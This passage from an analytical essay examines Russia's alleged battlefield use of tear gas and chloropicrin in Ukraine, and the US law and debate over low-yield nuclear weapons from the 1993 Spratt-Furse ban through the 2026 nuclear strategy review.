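Russia rejects all of this. Its envoy claimed that the 79-page Ukrainian report is based on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). In 2025, Russian diplomats told TASS that the OPCW's reports had no real basis and dismissed the grenades as "alleged trophies." In a November 2024 letter to the OPCW, Russia maintained that the investigation confirmed only that Ukraine had used riot-control agents against Russian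 troops, according to the American think tank FDD (2024).

Russia's criticism of the evidence has some basis, because Ukraine is a party to the war and collected every sample. But faking the incidents would have been difficult. The OPCW's experts found messages from the days in question on soldiers' phones, compared recordings of the sampling from several cameras, and interviewed witnesses with only an interpreter present. Ukraine would have had to stage the attacks at the time and coach everyone involved. The Telegram video is harder to judge because outsiders cannot easily check where it came from.

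Some Russians have also contradicted the official denial. In a statement that the OPCW published in July 2024, Britain cited a video, presented by a reporter for the state broadcaster Russia Today, that showed Russian forces dropping a gas grenade on Ukrainian troops. Luke Pollard, Britain's armed forces minister, later referred to Russia's "public admission" that it had used riot-control agents on the battlefield, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK addresses Russian use of chemical weapons in Ukraine*.

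The Ukrainian mission has argued that Russia is hiding its use of tear gas, because someone had deliberately erased most of the factory stamp on one recovered grenade. That may be true of that grenade, but the one in the OPCW's first report still had its Cyrillic markings.

Russia accuses Ukraine of the same crime. In July 2026 it told the OPCW that Ukrainian forces had used munitions containing chloropicrin, a choking agent, in the Donetsk region on January 6 and April 17, according to Aleshin (2026), in *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*. It has also accused them of mining and blowing up tanks of ammonia and acids. Russia expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027 to investigate its allegations, according to Fenin (2026), in *Следствие везли*. Ukraine says that its forces do not use riot-control agents of any type. The three OPCW reports cannot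 settle the matter because they cover only samples that Ukraine handed over.

### The chloropicrin allegation

Each government has thus accused the other of going beyond tear gas. Chloropicrin damages the lungs, and German forces fired it at Allied troops in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists it on Schedule 3, so it cannot count as a riot-control agent, and an army that uses it as a weapon breaks the treaty's central ban.

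In May 2024 the United States formally accused Russia of using chloropicrin, an accusation the Kremlin called baseless. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services also said that Russia was using it. The Permanent Representation of Ukraine reported that Ukrainian laboratories had found chloropicrin residues in 2024 in samples from suspected attacks. It also described a case, documented by a journalist for *The Times*, of a soldier who suffered lung damage and coughed up blood after exposure to toxic chemicals. The soldier's symptoms were more severe than those at Illinka, but symptoms alone are not enough to identify the chemical.

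The OPCW has not confirmed any use of chloropicrin in Ukraine. Its laboratories had instructions to look for all scheduled chemicals, including chloropicrin, and the findings in the three reports mention only CS. This is weak evidence against the allegation, because the reports cover five incidents out of thousands and investigators collected the samples one to seven days afterwards. Chloropicrin evaporates and breaks down quickly in the open, according to the Ukrainian mission, so an attack might leave little to find. The case that Russia used chloropicrin depends mostly on Ukrainian laboratories and on intelligence that Western governments have not published in detail. It is plausible, but much less certain than the case for CS.

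Even if the allegation is true, it does not show that using tear gas led to using chloropicrin. The United States made both accusations on the same day, when Ukraine was recording far fewer incidents than it would a year later. The heaviest reported use of tear gas therefore came after the first official American claim about chloropicrin.

Chemical attacks in Syria's civil war also did not escalate steadily from mild agents to severe ones. The deadliest, near Damascus in August 2013, used the nerve agent sarin. After Syria gave up its declared stocks, attackers repeatedly used chlorine, which is less lethal and has many ordinary uses. The Permanent Representation of Ukraine noted that OPCW investigators had concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita on October 1, 2016, injuring dozens of civilians. Attackers used sarin again in 2017. Their choice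 of chemical probably depended more on what they had and what they could deny than on how accustomed they had become to using gas.

### Sanctions, votes and the question of blame

Western governments and Ukraine have responded with sanctions. Chemistry World reports that Britain imposed them on Russia's chemical defense troops, their commander and two laboratories under them. In April 2025, Ukraine sanctioned the head of the company that it says makes the grenades. The European Union was preparing new measures in the autumn of 2026, according to UNN's *В ЕС призвали привлечь Россию к ответственности за применение химического оружия* (2026).

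OPCW members have also kept Russia off the organization's Executive Council. UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Russia failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row, getting 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia. The Russian envoy complained that countries with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the seats, according to Telyashev's *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом* (2026). The votes hurt Russia diplomatically, but they don't stop it from using chemical agents.

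Fewer countries may also be protesting. At the OPCW's annual conference in 2024, 59 countries joined a statement on chemical weapons in Ukraine. On November 25, 2026, during that year's conference, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. Nasz Dziennik's *Ponad 30 państw potępiło Rosję za stosowanie zakazanych środków chemicznych* (2026) lists all the EU members, Britain, Canada, Japan and several others as signatories, but not the United States, which had made the strongest accusation two years earlier. The two statements may not be comparable, since nonproliferation officials issued the second one. But other evidence also suggests that American interest has faded. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

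The main gap is that no international body has been assigning blame. For Syria, the OPCW had an Investigation and Identification Team to name those responsible. Crowley and Dando (2025), in *Development and use of riot control agents*, urged members to send a fact-finding mission to Ukraine and set up a similar team. A year later, in their November 25 statement, the 34 countries were still asking for the OPCW's mechanisms to identify the perpetrators.

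Ukraine's own investigation only partly fills the gap. The OPCW has approved its methods, which makes it more credible than an ordinary accusation, but governments reluctant to blame Russia can still describe it as the work of an interested party. An international team's findings would be harder to dismiss, though they might take a long time. The team investigating attacks in Syria issued its finding on Kafr Zeita more than nine years after the attack there.

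### Creep or open violation

If Ukraine's account is broadly right, Russia's use of CS is a clear violation of the treaty rather than a gray-zone step. Article I(5) plainly forbids dropping tear gas on soldiers in a dugout, and Russia has not claimed that the treaty allows it. Instead, Russia publicly accepts the rule by denying that it uses tear gas in battle and accusing Ukraine of using it. After the Moscow theater siege, by contrast, Russia defended its actions as lawful.

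Soldiers' use of the gas does seem to have crept up. The Ukrainian mission says that incidents were not widespread in 2022 but increased when Russia failed to win quickly. It says a new type of tear-gas grenade, introduced at the end of 2023, made the increase easier. This resembles the spread of CS in Vietnam, but the evidence is weaker because the account of Russian decisions comes from Ukraine, not from the army that used the gas.

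The police exemption may have helped Russia a little. The older of the two main grenades that Ukraine reports was originally a riot-control device, but the mission thinks Russia designed the newer one for the battlefield. A stricter rule for police would probably not have held back a state willing to do that, although without the exemption its stocks would have been harder to explain.

Other armies may also copy the practice if they conclude from Ukraine that tear gas works against dugouts and that the penalty is bearable. America's opponents in Vietnam began using tear gas too, but Ukraine says its forces have not, and the OPCW has not confirmed Russia's claims that they have.

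## The American ban on developing small nuclear weapons, 1993 to 2003

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so if the nuclear taboo is wearing down in small steps, the steps must be in what governments build, plan and say. The United States may have taken such a step in 2003, when Congress lifted its 1993 ban on research that could lead to new nuclear weapons of less than five kilotons, a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

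### Small weapons in the Cold War

Small nuclear weapons long predated the ban. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States supplied its forces in Europe and Asia with thousands of atomic artillery shells, short-range rockets and demolition charges. According to a reference entry by David Robertson, such weapons usually had a yield of about 10 kilotons, with one kiloton at the low end. A few were far smaller. The Davy Crockett, which soldiers could fire from a jeep, had the force of about 20 tons of TNT. Eisenhower compared nuclear weapons to bullets during this period.

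NATO came to rely on using these weapons first, perhaps within two or three days of the start of a war, because it expected to face far more Soviet tanks than it could stop. *Now Who's to Be Deterred?* (1991), an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, recalled the reasoning that small weapons would probably be fired first, that any nuclear use would escalate, and that the prospect of escalation would deter a Soviet attack.

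The neutron bomb caused the loudest public dispute. It was a small weapon that released more of its energy as radiation and less as blast, and its supporters wanted it to kill tank crews in West Germany without flattening German towns. Critics answered that leaders would be more willing to use a less destructive weapon. After protests in Europe, President Carter deferred production in April 1978. President Reagan ordered production in August 1981, but the finished weapons stayed in the United States.

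Any claim that small nuclear weapons lead to nuclear use has to explain why the low-yield weapons the United States already had did not. Senator John Warner made this point in the 2003 debate, which *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives* (Medalia 2003), a report for Congress's research service, covers in detail. He said that the United States had owned many such weapons through three decades of crises, and that none of those crises "came close to reaching the nuclear threshold." That goes too far, since American officials discussed using atomic bombs at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. But the United States used none there, or later in the Vietnam War, when its stock of battlefield nuclear weapons was near its peak.

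A defender of the creep theory could reply that fear of the Soviet Union kept these weapons unused, and that the real danger is a war against a weak country that cannot retaliate. Vietnam, one of Tannenwald's examples, was such a country, though it had powerful allies. By 1991 the Soviet threat was fading, and two analysts at an American weapons laboratory were thinking about this kind of war.

### A proposal for usable weapons

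On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles and take tactical weapons off its ships. Some bombs for aircraft remained in Europe. That autumn Thomas Dowler and Joseph Howard, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, published "Countering the Threat of the Well-Armed Tyrant," which argued for new, much smaller weapons.

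Dowler and Howard developed the idea the next year in *Potential Uses for Low-Yield Nuclear Weapons in the New World Order* (1992). They imagined that Saddam Hussein had attacked the first American troops to reach Saudi Arabia in 1990, before reinforcements arrived. The president might then have had to choose between losing the 82nd Airborne Division and using nuclear weapons that would kill huge numbers of civilians. Dowler and Howard called the American arsenal "self-deterring" in wars of this kind because no president would want to use such weapons.

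They proposed three sizes of weapon, to fill the gap between conventional bombs and the existing nuclear stockpile:

| Their name | Yield (tons of TNT) | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Micronuke | 10 | destroying bunkers and runways |
| Mininuke | 100 | shooting down missiles |
| Tinynuke | 1,000 | stopping an attacking army |

They thought the United States should keep several hundred low-yield weapons and be able to use tinynukes against an overwhelming attack, even if the enemy had not used nuclear weapons. They expected that this would seldom or never happen, because an enemy who believed the Americans would fire a small weapon would not attack. Making the weapons more usable would therefore make it less likely that anyone would have to use them.

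The argument works only if presidents hold back because the available weapons are too big. But the first reason Dowler and Howard listed for not using nuclear weapons against Iraq was a reluctance to use them at all, especially against a country that had none. A 10-ton weapon would not remove that objection. They also mentioned that some existing weapons had settings below the Hiroshima yield, so the president already had a smaller option in 1991.

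The laboratories had their own interest in the idea. In *Low-Yield Earth-Penetrating Nuclear Weapons*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, the physicist Robert Nelson mentions the cynical view that they wanted a new mission to protect their funding after the Cold War. Dowler and Howard said openly that one purpose of the work would be to preserve technical skill. The Air Force was also interested. It had reportedly struggled to destroy Iraqi bunkers, and in late 1991 it asked Los Alamos to study a very small warhead for the job. The Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, began a study of a "precision low-yield weapon" in fiscal 1992.

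### What Congress banned

In 1993, the House Armed Services Committee objected to developing very low-yield warheads. It wrote that they "threaten to blur the distinction between conventional and nuclear conflict," which could make another nation more likely to use nuclear weapons. The committee also worried that the warheads would harm the coming talks on a nuclear test ban and the 1995 conference that would decide whether to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It doubted that the military needed them, because conventional bombs were becoming so accurate.

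The Spratt-Furse provision, named after Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse, became law on November 30, 1993. It barred the energy secretary from conducting any research and development "which could lead to the production" of a new nuclear weapon of less than five kilotons. Weapons already in production were exempt. The laboratories could still modify existing weapons to make them safer or more reliable, design devices for tests, and study small weapons to understand what other countries or terrorists might build.

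The most important line was the taboo on using nuclear weapons, and designing one does not break it. Congress banned development, a much earlier step, to try to keep the country away from a point at which using one might look reasonable.

Medalia judged that the five-kiloton limit meant little to the armed forces or the laboratories. George Miller, a former head of weapons work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told him that most of the "low yield" designs that would greatly reduce unintended damage had yields above five kilotons. A six-kiloton weapon was legal, although it blurs the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons about as much as one just under the limit. Schelling saw this weakness in any limit on size.

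The phrase "could lead to" caused more trouble in practice, because a computer model or an experiment with metals might count as a step toward a small weapon. In 1999 the Energy Department's general counsel advised that a project's legality was "highly fact dependent." Opponents of the ban said that laboratory staff avoided any work of doubtful legality. That caution made the rule effective, but it also gave opponents a fair complaint.

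### Exceptions before the repeal

Congress made an exception to the ban seven years later. Senators Warner and Wayne Allard wanted to overturn it, according to Nelson, but Congress passed a weaker measure, which ordered a study of how to destroy deeply buried bunkers and let the laboratories do any "limited research and development" the study needed.

The July 2001 study made a case for small nuclear weapons, arguing that a sufficiently accurate, ground-penetrating bomb would destroy chemical or biological agents with a much lower yield. It added that the Defense Department had not asked for such a weapon.

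In December 2001 the George W. Bush administration finished its Nuclear Posture Review, a classified study of what nuclear weapons were for. Newspapers published leaked excerpts the following March. The review proposed keeping a smaller version of the Cold War arsenal, but it covered war with a range of possible enemies, not only Russia. It recommended better earth penetrators, warheads that did less unintended damage, and small teams at the laboratories to explore new designs. Officials argued that enemies would find the threat to use such weapons more credible, making it less likely that the weapons would be used.

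In 2002 Spratt, the ban's main author, agreed with Representative Curt Weldon to narrow it. Their amendment would have allowed research on small weapons and banned only their development. The House passed it by 362 votes to 53, but negotiators dropped it from the final bill.

Some of this looks like creep, since a narrow exception for one study led to an official argument for the weapons the law was meant to prevent. But the 2000 election and the attacks of September 11, 2001, probably mattered more. The Bush administration took office with a different view of nuclear weapons and would very likely have opposed the ban anyway.

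### The dispute over earth penetrators

The strongest practical argument for a small nuclear weapon was that it could destroy a bunker without destroying a city. A bomb that explodes a few meters underground sends much more of its energy into the ground than a surface explosion does, so it can destroy the same target with a lower yield. Dowler and Howard calculated that a buried 10-ton weapon could crush the same bunker as a 6,500-ton weapon on the surface, and that fallout above a level they specified would cover about 0.05 square kilometers instead of 300.

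Nelson (2002) argued against this hope in a technical paper. Even a missile made of the hardest steel breaks up if it hits the ground too fast, which limits how deep it can go. He put the limit at about 12 meters of reinforced concrete for a missile three meters long. A one-kiloton explosion must be about 90 meters down, in a carefully sealed hole, for the ground to contain it. A bomb that stops at 12 meters blows out a crater and throws radioactive dirt into the air. He estimated that a one-kiloton penetrator used in a typical city in a poor country would spread lethal fallout over several square kilometers and kill tens of thousands of civilians.

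His result does not directly contradict Dowler and Howard's figures, because one kiloton is a hundred times the yield of their micronuke. They also did not claim that the ground would contain the blast. They expected a highly radioactive crater and counted it as an advantage on an enemy runway. But Nelson did refute the looser claim, common in Washington, that a low-yield penetrator would be clean. A former Pentagon official had told the *Washington Post* that the country needed something to threaten a bunker under 300 meters of granite without killing the people around it, but no small weapon could do that.

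A National Academy of Sciences report largely settled the physics in April 2005. According to the summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Bunker Busters*, penetrators cannot go deep enough to contain a nuclear explosion, and at a given yield they kill about as many people as a surface burst. But they can destroy a buried target with a fifteenth to a twenty-fifth of the yield a surface burst would need, which could cut civilian casualties in a city by a factor of two to ten. An attack near a city could still cause from thousands to more than a million casualties. The academy also found that a nuclear weapon would destroy stored chemical or biological agents only if it went off inside the chamber that held them. A nuclear strike on a chemical weapons plant would probably kill many more civilians than the chemicals it released.

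The Bush administration's proposed Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator was a plan to put an existing bomb into a stronger case. The main candidate, the B83, had a yield in the megaton range. The five-kiloton ban therefore did not apply to the penetrator, and the Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons & Bunker Busters* treats it separately from the low-yield proposals. Public argument often conflated the two, but a small weapon might tempt a president because it did less harm, and the large penetrator because it could reach targets that nothing else could.

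The government already had one nuclear penetrator, the B61-11, introduced in 1997. Official policy was not to develop new nuclear weapons, but the Energy Department called the B61-11 a modification because it consisted of an older bomb's explosive in a hardened case. Its lowest setting was 0.3 kilotons, according to Nelson, far below the Spratt-Furse limit. The ban on new small weapons thus did not prevent the United States from having a small weapon with a new use.

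### The repeal

In March 2003 the administration asked Congress to repeal the ban. It said the law had a "chilling effect" on the training of young weapons scientists and stopped them from exploring ways to deter new threats. Representative Ellen Tauscher called the request "an ideology in search of a justification," as the Arms Control Association's *Administration Seeks Repeal of Ban on Nuclear Weapon Research* reports.

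The Senate debated lifting the ban on May 20. Senator Edward Kennedy made the slippery-slope argument, saying, "If we build it, we will use it." He also cited an estimate that a five-kiloton penetrator exploding near Damascus would kill 230,000 people within two years. Senator Dianne Feinstein did not believe assurances that the administration wanted only a study. Senator Jon Kyl replied that Congress would only be lifting a restriction on thinking and research, and would have to approve anything further.

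Kennedy's version was wrong as a prediction, since the United States had built thousands of small weapons and used none. In a later report, *Bunker Busters*, Medalia (2005) separated two ideas that both sides tended to confuse. If the nuclear threshold means the conditions a president would insist on before using any nuclear weapon, a new weapon arguably does not change it. But the new weapon might be useful in more of the situations that meet those conditions, which could make nuclear use more likely unless the weapon deterred those situations from arising. Medalia was writing about the earth penetrator, but the distinction applies just as well to small weapons.

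Senators voted 51 to 43 to set aside an amendment that would have kept the ban, then considered two ways of limiting the repeal. Senator Jack Reed wanted to allow research but forbid development engineering, the stage at which the laboratories turn a chosen design into one that a factory can produce. Warner's alternative allowed development engineering if Congress specifically authorized it. Reed said on the Senate floor, and Warner agreed, that a future administration would need Congress to lift a prohibition under Reed's version and to grant an authorization under Warner's. Warner's version passed by 59 votes to 38.

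The House wanted to allow research but ban development, and the final law instead followed the Senate. President Bush signed it on November 24, 2003. The law repealed Spratt-Furse but stated that the repeal did not authorize testing, acquiring or deploying a low-yield weapon. It also required specific authorization before engineering development could begin.

The new limit was in some ways easier to apply than the old one. Development engineering is a formal stage that usually costs far more than the studies before it, so Congress can easily see when a program reaches it. Nobody had to decide any longer whether an experiment with metals "could lead to" a weapon. But the law now allowed the government to develop small nuclear weapons if Congress approved.

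### Why no weapon followed

The government did not ask for a new low-yield warhead. The Congressional Research Service's *New Nuclear Warheads* (2018) states that the United States had not designed or developed one since the late 1980s.

The armed forces had not said they needed a new low-yield weapon. Linton Brooks, who ran the government's nuclear weapons agency, told the Senate in April 2003 that there was no requirement to develop any new weapon. The United States still had bombs and cruise missiles with low-yield settings, and conventional weapons kept improving. A new design might also have required a nuclear test, which would have ended the moratorium the country had kept since 1992. Nelson thought a small penetrator would almost certainly need a test, because designers would have to be sure the yield was not larger than planned. The laboratories replied that they could rely on designs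 they had already tested.

In the same month as the repeal, Congress halved the president's request for the earth penetrator to $7.5 million and withheld most of the money for new design concepts until it received a report on the stockpile. Some of the resistance came from the president's own party. Representative David Hobson, the Republican who chaired the relevant House subcommittee, said he worried about "sending the wrong message to the rest of the world," according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Authorizes New Weapons Research*.

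The penetrator came closer to showing how a study can turn into a weapon. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said in May 2003 that it was a study and "nothing more and nothing less." The next budget request included a plan that ran through engineering development and would cost $484.7 million over five years. Brooks said that the later figures were placeholders required by law and that nobody had decided to go ahead, but Tauscher saw a clear intent to build the weapon.

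The plan helped to end the program, whatever its intent. Congress gave the penetrator no money for fiscal 2005, and in October 2005 Senator Pete Domenici announced that the weapons agency had dropped its request and would work on conventional penetrators instead. Critics had warned of a slippery slope, and their warnings may have helped to prevent one. This possibility makes a theory of creep hard to disprove, because its supporters can credit the warning whenever the next step doesn't come. In this case, though, they have some evidence, since legislators did react to a visible plan for the next step.

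### Whether the repeal made later decisions easier

Congress authorized a new low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, the W76-2, in August 2018, fifteen years after the repeal. The long gap makes it less likely that the repeal led to the new warhead.

The old ban might not have stopped the W76-2. Outside estimates put the warhead's yield at about five kilotons or slightly more, close to the ban's limit and perhaps above it. The W76-2 was also a modification of an existing warhead, so it owed little to research the repeal had allowed. And a Congress willing to pay for the weapon could have repealed Spratt-Furse in the same bill. The repeal did make the politics a little easier, because supporters had to win approval for just one weapon, as Reed had foreseen, without also having to defend abolishing a 25-year-old ban on a whole class of them.

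The 2018 law replaced the requirement for specific authorization, which Congress had kept in 2003, with a requirement that the energy secretary specifically request the money, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which opposes new nuclear weapons, described this as the repeal of a 15-year prohibition. The trade publication Exchange Monitor reported that the law essentially kept the requirement for congressional approval. Exchange Monitor was right about the law, because a separate rule allows work on any new or modified nuclear weapon only if Congress authorizes the money. But the 2018 change removed nearly all of the special treatment of low-yield weapons.

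Amendments in 2022 and 2024 also loosened the general rule, which now applies only to work beyond the feasibility study, according to the U.S. Code. For anything earlier than that study, the Energy Department only has to notify Congress.

Between 1993 and 2018, American law went from forbidding research on small nuclear weapons to treating them much like large ones. Each change was modest, and its supporters could point to a safeguard that remained. Volokh recommends a firm block against a second step, and in 2003 that block was the requirement for specific authorization from Congress. In 2018 Congress authorized one warhead and, in the same section of the law, removed the requirement for all later ones.

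## New low-yield nuclear weapons, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 the first Trump administration requested two low-yield nuclear weapons. One was the W76-2, a submarine warhead that Congress authorized that year. The other was the SLCM-N, a nuclear-armed cruise missile that the Navy would launch at sea. The W76-2 entered service around the start of 2020. President Biden canceled the SLCM-N, but Congress revived it, and it is still in development. In 2026 the second Trump administration began preparing a strategy that would probably call for more weapons of this kind.

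### The warhead and the cruise missile

Both weapons originated in the Pentagon's February 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. Amato, whose Pentagon team drafted the review, recalls in *Not Imaginary* (2026) growing evidence at the time that Russia might use short-range nuclear weapons early in a war with NATO. The team concluded that the president would lack a proportionate response in that case. They wrote that the new weapons were not meant for nuclear war-fighting and would raise the nuclear threshold.

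The Navy could get the W76-2 quickly because it is a modified version of a roughly 90-kiloton warhead already on American submarines. In September 2018, after Congress had approved $65 million for the W76-2, two Democrats, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, sponsored bills to ban its development and fielding, according to Defense Daily's *Dems Bill Would Ban Already-Funded Low-Yield Nuclear Warhead*. The bills did not pass, and in February 2020 the Pentagon confirmed that the Navy had fielded the weapon. Outside analysts think the Navy has only about 25 of them.

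The Navy had kept an earlier nuclear cruise missile, a version of the Tomahawk, in storage from the early 1990s until the Obama administration retired it. In its 2022 posture review, the Biden administration canceled the new missile, the SLCM-N, but kept the W76-2, calling it "an important means to deter limited nuclear use." Common Dreams (2022) urged Congress that May to support the cancellation, but Congress used the defense policy law for fiscal 2024 to order the Pentagon to develop the missile. In May 2026, Tilden (2026) wrote in *Contriving Imaginary Gaps in Nuclear Deterrence* that the Navy planned to field it in 2034, but in September, Liang (2026) gave the date as 2032 in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*.

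The B61-13, a new bomb for aircraft, is a poor example of a trend toward small weapons, although some press accounts also describe it as low-yield. The Pentagon wanted it for large and hardened targets. When the Pentagon announced the bomb in October 2023, officials said its yield would be similar to that of an older bomb, the B61-7. The government does not publish that figure, but outside experts put the B61-7's maximum at 360 kilotons, about 24 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Crews can also set the B61-13 quite low, because bombs in this family have several yield settings.

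### The 2026 review

In March 2026 the Pentagon announced a review of nuclear strategy. The administration had decided against a full posture review, in which other departments take part. On August 5, Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, described where the review was heading at a conference near Omaha.

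Liang reports that Colby wanted "rationally employable, limited options" that might keep a nuclear exchange from spiraling out of control. Colby said the United States needed a plausible plan that did not depend on blowing up the world. He also argued that U.S. stakes in a regional crisis may not be existential and that U.S. nuclear strategy should reflect this, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Neither official said which weapons the review would recommend, but Liang infers that the new options probably mean more types of tactical weapons, which are short-range and intended for use on or near a battlefield.

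The Pentagon had apparently not published the review by early December 2026. On November 25, the Russian newspaper Kommersant described the strategy as still in development.

The president will use the review to update his guidance on when and how the armed forces should plan to use nuclear weapons. Congress is supposed to receive a report on such changes 60 days before they take effect. But Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* that the law ties that report to a nuclear posture review, which the administration is not conducting. The House Armed Services Committee proposed extending the requirement to any "similar" evaluation. Without that change, the administration might argue that it does not have to send Congress a report.

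In June 2026, however, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would authorize two new tactical weapons, one launched from the surface and one from the air. The Defense and Energy Departments had not asked for money for either. The 2003 law had relied on the government having to ask Congress for permission, but the committee proposed giving permission without a request.

NBC News reported that the review would also put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be fired, a mission that requires more American warheads as Russia and China add theirs. The Arms Control Association is wary of limited nuclear options, but it acknowledges that dropping this mission might help the three countries avoid an arms race in large weapons. Some Republicans in Congress object to this change because they think the United States can credibly threaten a small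 nuclear strike only if it would also win a large exchange.

### How a small weapon might deter a small attack

An example illustrates the supporters' argument. Suppose Russia invades a Baltic state, NATO's conventional forces begin to win, and Russia fires one small nuclear weapon at a NATO air base. The US president could reply with a much larger weapon, but Russia might then destroy American cities. Most presidents would hesitate to take that risk over one air base. If Russian leaders foresee the hesitation, they may think a single small strike would end the war on their terms.

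Breaking Defense (2026) describes the choice as a no-win situation, in which the president must either do nothing or respond on a catastrophic scale. Supporters say that a small American weapon would let the president answer one small strike with another. They argue that Russia's leaders, knowing they would gain nothing by striking first, would not do so. Correll made the same point, saying that more launchers would "raise the threshold" at which an adversary would consider nuclear use.

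Anyone arguing for a new low-yield weapon has to explain why the existing American ones are not enough. NATO already keeps American nuclear bombs with low-yield settings in Europe for fighter aircraft to drop. Amato answers that a war might go on for weeks or months before anyone used a nuclear weapon. By then Russia might have attacked the air bases and storage sites with conventional weapons, and NATO might have lost many of the aircraft and crews in ordinary combat. Russian air defenses might also stop the remaining planes. The United States has no fighter aircraft with a nuclear role in the western Pacific.

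This is a reasonable military worry, but it does more to justify the W76-2 than the weapons after it. The W76-2 is carried on submarines, which are hard to find at sea, and their missiles are hard to shoot down. Supporters of further weapons want more. Amato cites a list by Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, of what a credible regional force needs, including a range of yields and a continuous presence in Europe and Asia. Few arsenals would meet every item on the list, so it doesn't show how much capability is enough.

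The argument also covers only retaliation, yet a weapon bought to answer a nuclear strike can also start a nuclear war. Colby and Correll did not say clearly which use they meant. They said the government's declared policy would not change, but that policy already allows first use in extreme circumstances, including in response to some non-nuclear attacks. According to Liang, a 2022 report by Colby and a co-author recommended planning for limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and China's defense industry. Other American analysts want the United States to use small nuclear weapons to stop an invasion of Taiwan, which could make it the first to cross the nuclear threshold in that war.

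### Russia's weapons and doctrine

The case for the new American weapons rests largely on Russia's arsenal and what Russia might do. American officials have estimated that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 nuclear warheads for short-range missiles, aircraft, ships and air defenses. The United States has about 200 comparable bombs, roughly half of them in Europe. In June 2026, President Putin boasted about this advantage and said Europeans were "more or less defenseless" against such weapons. Tilden notes, however, that Russia's shorter-range missile systems performed much worse in Ukraine than expected.

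The 2018 posture review attributed to Russia a strategy that Western analysts call "escalate to de-escalate," in which Russia would fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten its opponents into ending a war on Russia's terms. Military writers discussed the idea in a Russian defense journal in 1999, when Russia's conventional forces were very weak. An official Russian policy document from 2020 says that nuclear deterrence should prevent a conflict from escalating and help end it on acceptable conditions.

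Skeptics reply that this sentence describes what deterrence is for and does not instruct anyone to strike early. The same document allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only when "the very existence of the state" was in danger. Many specialists take a middle position. They think Russian planners do prepare limited strikes, but for a large war that Russia is losing, and they doubt Russia would use them to secure a quick gain in a small war.

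The difference affects how well the American weapons might deter Russia. A government considering a low-risk gamble might well change its mind if its opponent can reply in kind. But if Russian leaders believe they are about to lose everything, the exact size of the American reply may matter much less to them.

Putin approved a revised version of the policy on November 19, 2024, days after news that the United States had let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. It changed the rule in three main ways:

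- Russia may now use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity, or to those of its ally Belarus.
- It treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear one as a joint attack by both.
- It may consider using nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones are about to cross its border.

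On paper, this clearly lowers the threshold, since an attack can threaten a country's territory without endangering the existence of the state. The new terms are also vague, and Russian leaders decide what counts as "critical". They probably wanted the uncertainty, because it might make Western governments more cautious about helping Ukraine.

Russia's actions have been more reassuring. In April 2022 CIA director William Burns said that nobody could take lightly the possibility of Russia using low-yield weapons, though he saw no sign that it was preparing to. That fall Russian troops retreated from most of the Kharkiv region and from the city of Kherson, and in August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region. Russia did not respond to any of this with nuclear weapons. It has the world's largest stock of short-range nuclear weapons and a loosened doctrine, and it has been fighting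 a hard war on its border since 2022.

That does not prove that limited nuclear use is unthinkable for Russia. Its restraint may have come partly from warnings by the United States, China and India, or from the lack of a military target important enough to justify a nuclear strike. NATO's forces were also not fighting Russia directly, so the exact situation that worried the 2018 reviewers has not occurred.

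### Tilden and Amato on the "deterrence gap"

In May and June 2026, two former American officials, Jay Tilden and Paul Amato, debated in the online magazine War on the Rocks whether the United States has a gap in its deterrent. Tilden had worked at the Energy Department for some 30 years, partly on nuclear weapons security, and Amato had been the Pentagon's director for nuclear deterrence policy for 12 years.

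Tilden objects to the claim that the president would be helpless without the proposed low-yield weapons. He does not oppose small nuclear weapons as such, and he grants that the proposed systems might be useful in a war. But the United States can already respond to a small nuclear strike with conventional forces or with nuclear weapons of various yields. In his view, advocates have turned a preference for a proportionate and immediate response into a rule, and then mistaken the rule for a military limitation. Nothing obliges a president to follow it. If China destroyed an American carrier group with a small nuclear weapon, Chinese leaders could not be sure that the president would not attack Shanghai in response.

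Tilden thinks that talking about a deterrence gap may create one. If officials keep saying that the United States cannot deter a limited strike until the SLCM-N arrives, they are telling China that it has until 2034 to attack Taiwan. If Congress then cancels the missile, the country will have fallen short of its own standard for deterrence. He cites a precedent from 2007, when three cabinet secretaries warned that deterrence might suffer in the long term unless Congress paid for a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Congress refused the following year, the laboratories kept refurbishing the old warheads, and many of the same officials went back to vouching for them.

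Amato replies that officials reached their conclusions through careful work. Participants in the 2018 review began with briefings from the intelligence agencies, and Tilden's own agency had several chances to object. He adds that the Biden administration's review, a bipartisan commission in 2023 and Congress all saw the same problem. He argues against keeping quiet about the weaknesses because Russia and China study American forces closely and already know about them, and because Congress needs a public explanation before it spends the money.

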